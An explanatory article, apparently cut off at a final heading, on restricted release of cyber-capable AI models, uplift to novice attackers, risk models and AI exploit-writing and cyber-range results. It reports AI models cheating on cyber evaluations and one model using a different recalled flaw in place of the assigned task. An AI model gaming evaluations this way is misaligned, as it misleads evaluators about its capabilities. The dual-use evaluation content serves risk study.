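# Does Restricted Release of a Cyber-Capable AI Model Keep Attacks Out of Reach of Less-Skilled Attackers?

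## What is a restricted release of a cyber-capable AI model?

A restricted release gives an AI model only to users whom its developer has chosen or vetted. In 2026 developers turned to restricted release for "cyber-capable" models, which can find security flaws in software, write working attacks on those flaws, or carry a break-in through many steps with little human help. This work used to require specialists. It is also dual-use, because a company and a criminal need the same skill to find flaws in the company's product. Developers who restrict such a model hope to give defenders a head start, a period in which the people who maintain important software have the capability and most attackers do not.

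### Flaws, exploits and attack chains

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that lets someone do what the system's rules should prevent. Programmers' mistakes often cause vulnerabilities, but so can bad configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of such flaws. CERT/CC defines an exploit as "software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect".

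Suppose a dog owner notices that the latch on the garden gate is loose. The loose latch is the vulnerability, and spotting it takes a good eye. The dog can't get out until it learns to lean on the gate, nose the latch up and push before the latch drops again. That routine is the exploit. The owner can replace the latch without working out the routine, though watching the dog do it would show whether the repair was urgent.

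An AI model's skill at finding software flaws can differ greatly from its skill at exploiting them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that an earlier model from their employer, the American AI company Anthropic, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and almost never produced a working exploit on its own.

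A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is a flaw that the maker has announced and fixed, but that remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the fix shows an attacker where to look.

An attacker can seldom reach their goal with a single exploit. An attack chain is the full sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal, and a person who cannot adapt when one step fails will usually get stuck there. Researchers test models on whole chains in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with no real victims. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a range that simulates a corporate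 network of about 20 machines and has a 32-step attack chain. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain.

### Agents, weights and safeguards

A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent is a model that can run tools, read the results and choose its next step, for hours if necessary. Attack chains consist of this kind of work, so security researchers worry more about agents than about chatbots.

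A model's weights are a very large file of numbers that stores what the model has learned. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep this file on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and run the model privately. This lets users keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their own tasks, and not worry that the developer will change or retire it.

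Whether the developer keeps the weights also determines which safeguards can work. Safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and banning abusers. Filters, monitoring and bans work only if users have to reach the model through the developer. The effects of training remain in released weights, but AISI warns that people who hold the weights can often reverse them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the open release of weights irreversible, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

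### The announcement of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The name was already public. The company had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model the month before, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026).

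Anthropic provided access through a programme for defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations, unnamed, that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later said the initial group numbered roughly 50. These organisations could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, which is freely shared and runs much of the internet. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

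Anthropic said it restricted the release because such models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because others who were less careful might soon have the same capability. It wanted the makers of the most important software to start fixing flaws before then.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote on the day of the launch that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" for the company that made it. But *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* still concludes that the caution was warranted. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had no stake in Anthropic's launch, and they had been describing a surge of AI-written reports of software flaws, many of them good.

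Anthropic then widened access in steps, a practice called staged access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organisations on 2 June. They came from more than 15 countries, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a Queen Mary University of London study of the programme. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join at any stage, because Anthropic's terms already excluded them from all its models. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access, and said it would move existing partners into one of the tiers. By then access covered a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

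OpenAI had tried something similar seven years earlier. Its *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a text generator, but OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and when it released the largest version it had seen ["no strong evidence of misuse so far"]. Unlike Anthropic, which extended access to users in stages, OpenAI mainly released stronger versions to the public in stages.

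### Between secrecy and open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that outsiders cannot use to systems whose every component is public. For cyber-capable models, developers mostly use or debate five options.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Everything, including keeping the model's existence secret | DeepMind's language model Gopher when Solaiman wrote |
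| Chosen partners | Organisations the developer picks | Set terms, monitor use, withdraw access | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Verified users | People or organisations that apply and pass a check | The same, across many more users | Anthropic's programme of October 2026 |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer | Block dangerous requests, monitor use, ban accounts | The public versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
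| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Very little | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |

A developer can combine these kinds of release. Mosk notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI sell public versions that restrict high-risk cyber uses and offer less restricted ones only to vetted security professionals. In partner programmes, verified access and ordinary hosted release, the weights stay with the developer. Researchers call this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains as providing a capability through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. A developer can always move a model down the table, but it cannot move one back up from the last row.

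People can also get around access restrictions. Solaiman points out that approved users can share a login or a screen with people the developer never approved. Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but sees its main drawback as giving whoever controls access power over who may use an important technology, while letting fewer outsiders examine it.

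### Two questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about restricted release tend to confuse two questions. One is whether the model reduces the skill an attack needs. The other is whether restricting the model changes who benefits from it, given what attackers can get without it.

A model's uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with the resources they would otherwise have. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit. This anecdote is weak evidence about less-skilled attackers, meaning people who can run ready-made tools but cannot find flaws, write exploits or adapt when a plan fails. Engineers at an AI company are more skilled than that, and the anecdote doesn't include a comparison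 with what they could have done without the model.

Even if a model helps attackers a lot, restricting it might achieve nothing if an equally good model is free to download. If the model helps professionals a lot but novices only a little, restricting it could be well worth doing but have almost no effect on less-skilled attackers, who would have failed even with the model.

It is harder to establish whether restriction changes who benefits, because that depends on what would have happened without it. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it saw no strong evidence of misuse, but we would expect that whether the staged release worked or the model was never much use to wrongdoers. Other groups also replicated the model, which makes it harder still to credit the staged release. Two alternatives to a restriction are worth considering when judging its effect.

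Comparing the real world with one in which the developer releases the model to everyone at once isolates the effect of the restriction. Kapoor and colleagues proposed the same approach for open-weight models. They count only the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as web search.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares public release, an embargo and defender-first release using a mathematical game in which an attacker and a defender race over the same flaws. The attacker must find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has more to do, because they must find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Public release speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. An embargo, which withholds the model from both, keeps them at the pace of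 the previous generation of models. Only releasing the model to defenders first gives them an advantage. The argument is sound, but it depends on attackers staying a generation behind for as long as the developer withholds the model.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption. Attackers and defenders without access both look for substitutes, by stealing a model, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a rival's release. If a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, and the capability is worth q to it, then immediate release would leave it better off after t years by an expected

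q × e^(−λt)

compared with restriction. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, then, restriction is still denying the sophisticated attackers about 39% of the capability's value, and the defenders about 50%. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, have a λ near zero, and restriction denies them nearly all of it. The rates are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Still, the formula shows why "does restriction work?" has no single answer: the same policy can hold back amateurs, barely slow a state agency, and cost defenders outside the programme more than it costs that agency.

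The other alternative is a world in which nobody built the model. Comparing the restricted release with that world helps show whether building the model and then restricting it left people safer than before. A comparison with immediate release can't show this, because almost any restriction looks good next to giving everyone a powerful attack tool on the same day. But the comparison with the unbuilt model can mislead in the opposite direction if it assumes nothing else would have changed without Mythos Preview. Other developers were working on similar capabilities, so some of the harm or benefit would have arrived later anyway.

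The programme's own data supply neither baseline. Mosk found that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. But the excluded firms had other AI tools, and Mosk cautions that the result compares access to Mythos Preview with those tools, not AI with no AI.

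## Why might automating skilled work let less-skilled people mount complex attacks?

The worry about less-skilled attackers starts from a shortage of labour. The argument runs:

1. Complex attacks need skills that few people have.
2. This shortage limits who attacks and how often.
3. An AI model can supply the skills on request.
4. Enough people who lack the skills would like to attack.
5. So attacks will increase as AI spreads.

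Murphy and Stone (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. In *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to cut attackers' costs and increase the number of attackers.

Restricting a model's release only limits would-be attackers' access to skills. If something other than a lack of skill was holding them back, withholding the model changes little.

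### Is skill what holds attackers back?

Murphy and Stone first point out that many targets are easy to attack. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Most weakly defended organisations still avoid serious attacks, and they conclude that this is because trained attackers are scarce, since there are plenty of targets. Well-paid software jobs draw away many people who have the skills, and the threat of prosecution deters others.

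In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make a similar argument based on costs. They argue that finding flaws, building exploits and carrying out sophisticated deception have been expensive enough to keep complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. Finding one zero-day can take an expert months. If AI does much of that work, those stages become much cheaper and more people can afford the whole attack.

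But many weak companies may also escape because attacking them isn't profitable. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, yet victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' bitcoin address. If attackers leave some companies alone because they can't profit from them, more technical skill won't lead them to attack those companies.

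### What novices could already buy

Cybercrime came to require much less skill even before AI, as *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. As online communities grew in the 1990s, beginners began running tools that other people had written, with little idea of how they worked. The underground calls these beginners "skids", short for script kiddies.

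Sellers of attack tools then found that their customers needed a lot of help, and that they could make more money by running the tools for customers and selling the results. This became known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Some groups now specialise in gaining access to companies' systems, while others rent out networks of hijacked computers. Most cybercrime now uses ready-made parts.

This history partly supports the argument, since it shows that cybercrime can grow into an industry when it requires less skill. But it also shows that novices already have a strong alternative to AI. A novice who wants to knock a website offline can rent the tools to do it, so they gain almost nothing from a model that could write the same program from scratch. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that low-skilled users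 got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Their study was published in March 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview came out.

An AI agent may succeed where a script fails, because it can adapt when the target isn't set up as the script's author expected. If AI does let novices carry out complex attacks, this ability to adapt will probably matter more than the agent's knowledge of standard steps, which novices could already get from ready-made tools.

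### The work in an attack, stage by stage

Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard description of an attack, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which has seven stages from studying the target to achieving the goal. The table below groups the stages by the kind of work they involve and adds getting paid, which criminals seeking money also need to do after the chain ends.

| Work | What needed an expert before AI | What a less-skilled attacker could already get |
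|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Judging which victims and systems are worth the effort | Public information and automatic scanning tools |
| Preparing an exploit or malicious program | Finding a new flaw and building a reliable exploit for it | Published exploits for known flaws; rented malicious software |
| Getting in | Breaking into a well-defended system or fooling a wary employee | Stolen passwords; access that a specialist has already gained; scam templates |
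| Keeping and extending access | Finding a way through an unfamiliar network without setting off alarms | Standard tools, which work best on badly run networks |
| Stealing or locking data | Working out what the victim can least afford to lose | Programs that copy or encrypt files |
| Getting paid | Little technical skill, but contacts, nerve and a name that victims take seriously | Help from a criminal group, if it accepts the attacker |

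Sellers found it hardest to package the search for new flaws and the movement through a victim's network, because products and networks differ so much. An adaptable agent could help a novice most with these two tasks.

How much help the novice gets depends on whether the model coaches them or does the work. Murphy and Stone say a model can already guide someone through setting up and using existing tools, and they think it may soon do everything except choose the target and the objective. A coached novice still has to judge whether the advice is good. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes a small experiment from June 2023 in which ChatGPT helped novices produce working commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. An agent that runs its own commands can discover many of its mistakes from the results, so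 this weakness should matter less now than in 2023.

### Barriers that technical skill does not remove

The best evidence on these barriers comes from a workshop that the research organisation SaferAI and its partners held with nine cybersecurity experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the experts expected AI to change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment, and many attackers now also steal the data. The groups that write the software often leave the break-ins to recruits, called affiliates.

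Some of the experts argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is being accepted. LockBit, a prominent ransomware group, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin, which has been worth tens of thousands of dollars in most recent years. A newcomer with a better AI model still needs that money and a criminal group's trust.

Others thought newcomers could manage without a group by using old ransomware code that is now public, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Some participants countered that an unknown attacker's threats would be less credible, even if their software worked just as well, because established groups have names that victims recognise and blogs that people read.

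These are the opinions of nine people about one kind of crime, and they were considering teams of about ten attackers with around $1 million in resources. The need to be admitted to an affiliate programme is also a barrier mainly for people who want a ransom. Someone who wants to cause damage, impress friends or steal a secret doesn't need such a programme, so a lack of technical skill may be a larger share of what stops them.

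Other obstacles are organizational. Hughes and colleagues argue that logistics, administration and business sense matter more than coding in large-scale cybercrime, and that many schemes fail to grow because criminals can't automate the boring work of cashing out and managing customers. AI could help with some of this, since a criminal business can use the same project management, translation and customer service tools as a legal one. But ordinary AI products already do this work, and they would remain just as available if a model unusually good at finding software flaws were restricted.

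### Do enough people want to attack?

It is hard to count the people who would attack if they knew how. Murphy and Stone's point about well-paid software jobs explains why many skilled people stay honest, but it applies less to novices, who have no software salary to lose. This makes it more plausible that many novices would attack if they could, but doesn't show it.

In interviews with people who work on online safety for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), one participant predicted that easy tools would tempt people who had not committed fraud before to try it. That prediction is about scams, and someone willing to use AI to write a dishonest message might still be unwilling to hack a hospital.

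Hughes and colleagues add that new members of the underground value its friendships and shared identity as much as the knowledge they gain. A private AI tutor replaces only part of what attracted them.

Automation could weaken the fear of arrest. Investigators identify attackers partly by the tools they reuse and the hours they work, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to make these signs less distinctive, so that more people risk an attack. However, a novice who uses a hosted model rather than an open-weight one leaves its developer a record of their requests.

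Murphy and Stone also consider whether attackers hold back on purpose to avoid provoking a government response. They doubt this restraint would last if many more attackers joined in, because more people would find it harder to coordinate. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, the alleged attackers said they had not intended to cause widespread fuel shortages.

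### New attackers, busier attackers and stronger attackers

An increase in attacks may not come from novices. AI can enable new people to attack, let existing attackers do more, or help experts reach targets that were previously too well defended. Only an increase in new attackers means that the barrier to entry has fallen.

DFRLab separates newcomers from improving experts because the two call for different policies. A large number of new attackers, even clumsy ones, could overwhelm organisations that already struggle with basic security. Stronger experts are a greater concern for national security, since the most skilled attackers often work for states and target sensitive systems. Rodriguez and colleagues instead distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

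Murray and colleagues define three measures of their own. Efficacy uplift is the rise in an attack's chance of success, and target uplift is the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims. Volume uplift is

(actors × attempts per actor, with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

The number of attacks is a sensible measure for a defender who wants to know how many to expect, but it can't show whether novices have started carrying them out. One experienced attacker who works eleven times as fast as before produces as many attacks as that attacker and ten novices would if they all worked at the old pace.

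Counting the people who commit a particular crime can also mislead. Some experts in the ransomware workshop thought that existing groups might start attacking smaller companies. The number of groups attacking small companies would then rise even if no one new had turned to crime.

### The standard risk model

To keep these effects apart, risk analysts break the expected harm from a type of attack into four factors:

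expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

Murray and colleagues apply this to nine types of attack, from email scams by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimate each factor without AI, then ask how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve security test problems of a given difficulty.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given that the attacker has completed the steps before it. AI can therefore greatly improve a novice's chance of completing a long attack by helping a little at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has ten steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each. The whole attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time, because 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001. If AI raises the chance at each step to 63%, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time, ten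 times as often. But one hard step that AI doesn't help with can keep the chance low. Even if AI makes the other nine steps certain, a novice with a 1% chance at the last step will complete the attack only 1% of the time.

Estimated losses were higher with 2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but none of the four factors consistently drove the increase. The increase was largest for amateur email scams, but across the nine scenarios, less capable attackers did not consistently gain more than capable ones. For ransomware, the estimated number of actors attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones changed little, so there was no clear sign of target uplift.

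These results are a weak guide to how much AI increases risk. The nine experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the models estimated, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also don't account for how defenders might respond, though defenders could use AI too.

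The method is especially hard to apply to attacks that novices have never attempted. Murray and colleagues give the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If none of them do this today, multiplying the current number by any uplift still gives zero, so someone has to guess how many would start.

In their model, Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker can use the AI's dangerous abilities in full. They note that they could multiply by one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. A restricted release is meant to reduce this probability.

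### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 skilled attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time. Together they carry out 1,000 × 10 × 0.10 = 1,000 successful attacks a year.

Suppose there are also 20,000 novices who each make 5 attempts a year. If 0.1% of their attempts succeed, they have 100 successes a year. If AI raises that rate to 1%, they have 1,000, as many as the skilled attackers, even though 99% of their attempts still fail. For simplicity, this example leaves out any help AI gives the skilled attackers.

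Now suppose that only 1,000 of the 20,000 novices are motivated enough to try.

| Invented case | Skilled attackers' successes | Novices' successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 novices, without AI | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 20,000 novices, with AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 novices, without AI | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |
| 1,000 novices, with AI | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |

AI makes the novices ten times as successful in both cases, but total successes rise by 82% with 20,000 novices and by less than 5% with 1,000. Even an experiment that measured the tenfold improvement perfectly wouldn't show which case matches reality.

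Limited access reduces the number of extra successes much as limited motivation does. If all 20,000 novices are willing but a restriction lets only one in ten use the model, extra successes fall from 900 to 90, assuming the other nine in ten find no substitute.

The harm also depends on who the victims are. If a successful attack costs the victim an average of $1 million when the attacker is skilled and $20,000 when the attacker is a novice, the near-doubling of successful attacks in the larger case raises total losses by less than 2%. The increase would be larger if AI let novices reach the same victims as experts.

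Skilled attackers need a much smaller improvement to have the same effect. They could add 900 successful attacks by raising their success rate from 10% to 19%, or by making 19 attempts a year instead of 10. A sharp rise could therefore come entirely from attackers who were already skilled.

The factors also affect one another. At a 1% success rate, a novice who makes five attempts a year succeeds about once in 20 years, which gives them little reason to take up crime. If an agent could make 500 attempts a year for the same effort, that novice would succeed about five times a year, and many more people might think it worth trying. But Hughes and colleagues point out that criminals already compete for customers, hosting and machines to hijack, so each success would probably become harder to get as more newcomers joined.

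## What can the restricted models do in tests?

Finding new flaws and moving through an unfamiliar network are two parts of an attack that criminals have had trouble packaging into the ready-made tools they sell. Anthropic has mainly tested whether its restricted models can find flaws and write exploits for them, while AISI has tested whether they can attack a whole simulated network. In nearly all these tests the model works alone, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a novice could do with it.

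### Writing exploits

In one of its tests, Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for an old version of the web browser Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found flaws in that version, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had fixed them in the next. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway on another 29 attempts. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws.

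By September 2026 the test was almost too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports 245 working exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 221 for the previous model, Claude Mythos 5. But the test uses only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting an ordinary user's browser would also have to get through that barrier.

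In another test, models try to find new flaws in fully patched open-source software. In the April version, Anthropic gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points, spread over roughly 1,000 projects, and graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from one to five. Level five is a full takeover, in which the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but one success may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which program they break.

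Anthropic later ran a smaller version of this test, with about 830 starting points where it already knew a crash was possible. Mythos 5.1 gained control of 17 targets, Mythos 5 of 13, and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, of 4. All three models caused some kind of crash in about 80% of attempts, so the restricted models were much better at exploiting flaws but hardly better at finding them.

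Anthropic designed both of these tests itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results from two tests that university researchers developed. In both, the model is given a known flaw and has to write an exploit for it. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software, including Linux. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, and the ExploitBench researchers checked the results on theirs.

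| Test | What Anthropic counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Successful attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Patched open-source software | Full takeovers from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Flaws exploited within two hours, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview failed on more than four-fifths of the ExploitGym tasks, even though the researchers had switched off some standard protections. It did better on ExploitBench, where the protections stay on. One of its exploits there used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the test, and another expert had discussed but dismissed as too complex.

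Cheng and colleagues also tested attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They chose 12 contracts that real thieves had exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. This kind of theft matters for novices because the exploit delivers the money directly, so they don't need a ransomware group's trust or a name that victims recognise. They still have to cash out without getting caught.

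Some of these scores may overstate the models' skill, because most of the tests use flaws that are already public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench but warns that memory may have inflated it. On one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that version, GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

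Carlini and colleagues had the model search for zero-days because it couldn't find new flaws from memory. They said Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that it rated as high or critical in severity. Outside security contractors had reviewed 198 of its reports by then, and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The model couldn't turn every serious flaw it found into a working attack, including one in software that cloud companies use to keep customers apart.

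### Attacking a simulated network

AISI starts with capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained puzzles that the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text. It sorts them by the experience a person would usually need. An "apprentice" task calls for one to three years in cybersecurity, and an "expert" task for ten or more. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the April version of Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them. But only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time are expert tasks.

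A puzzle tests one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges. "The Last Ones", the corporate range with the 32-step attack chain, consists of four smaller networks. AISI gives the model a foothold inside and a goal that requires it to explore the network, break into one machine after another and end with control of the whole network. The range's weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, are common in real organisations.

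Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at this range. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would finish three or fewer attempts in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more in about another quarter.

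The newer version improved more clearly on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. It completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never did. The April version got stuck on the ordinary computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

Differences between versions also explain some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that some unimpressed people were discussing an earlier version. Others relied on tests on which several models scored close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

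Later models have finished "The Last Ones" more reliably. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reproduces AISI's findings that Opus 5 finished the range in 8 of 10 attempts and that Mythos 5 performed comparably. Neither completed "Cooling Tower". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that four closed models that developers had released, including GPT-5.5, had finished "The Last Ones" by August. As of late October, AISI had listed no range scores on its blog for Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

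The institute also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so a completed task may not always show the skill AISI meant to test.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it had access to them. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because its ranges are easier than real networks in several ways:

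- Nobody defends the network while the model attacks it.
- The model loses nothing by setting off alarms.
- AISI supplies the first access to the network.
- The designers have planted a path that leads to the goal.

The ranges begin after the break-in, but this isn't a big problem because a novice with money can buy access from a criminal who specialises in break-ins. The lack of alarms matters more. In a test, a model that finishes three times in ten needs a little over three attempts on average to succeed, and the failures use only computing time. On a real network, the first failure may lead defenders to shut the attacker out.

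AISI's newer range, "Doing Life", resembles "The Last Ones" but has antivirus software on every machine and a few other basic protections. No model had completed all 23 steps when Anthropic published the Opus 5 results, but Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had reached step 21, and Opus 5 reached step 22. The models got this far despite the protections, though nobody responded to the alarms on this range either.

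Irregular, a company that tests AI models' attack skills, has measured evasion directly. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% on short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had already averaged 51% on evasion. If that pattern holds for other models, the ranges don't test the skill that has improved least.

In Irregular's largest test, models try to break into current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. This test also has no planted flaws, so a way in may not exist. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

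The tests can also understate what the models can do. AISI stops each attempt at a range after 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast models seem to be improving. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so a determined attacker could afford to go well past AISI's limit with models at that price.

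### How fast the models are improving

To measure progress, AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that it can complete with a given reliability. The method has four steps:

1. AISI estimates how long each of its contained tasks would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest.
2. It runs each model on the tasks and records how often it succeeds.
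3. It uses these results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

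2^(12/d)

This is about 2.8 when d is 8 and about 5.9 when d is 4.7. After a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would become 45 minutes at the slower rate and just over an hour and a half at the faster rate.

The faster estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI progress on software work in general, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

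Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had too few hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results don't show how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. It did this even though AISI allowed it just 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep the results comparable with older models' results.

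The time horizon is also a narrow measure. A model whose horizon doubles can do longer puzzles by itself, but this doesn't mean that twice as many people can carry out attacks, or that an attack on a defended company is twice as likely to work. For less-skilled attackers, the growth matters mainly because they have to step in less often. If a model is likely to go wrong after 16 minutes, its user must be able to spot and correct the mistake. They need to do this much less with a model that can reliably do a day's work.

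### The engineers without security training

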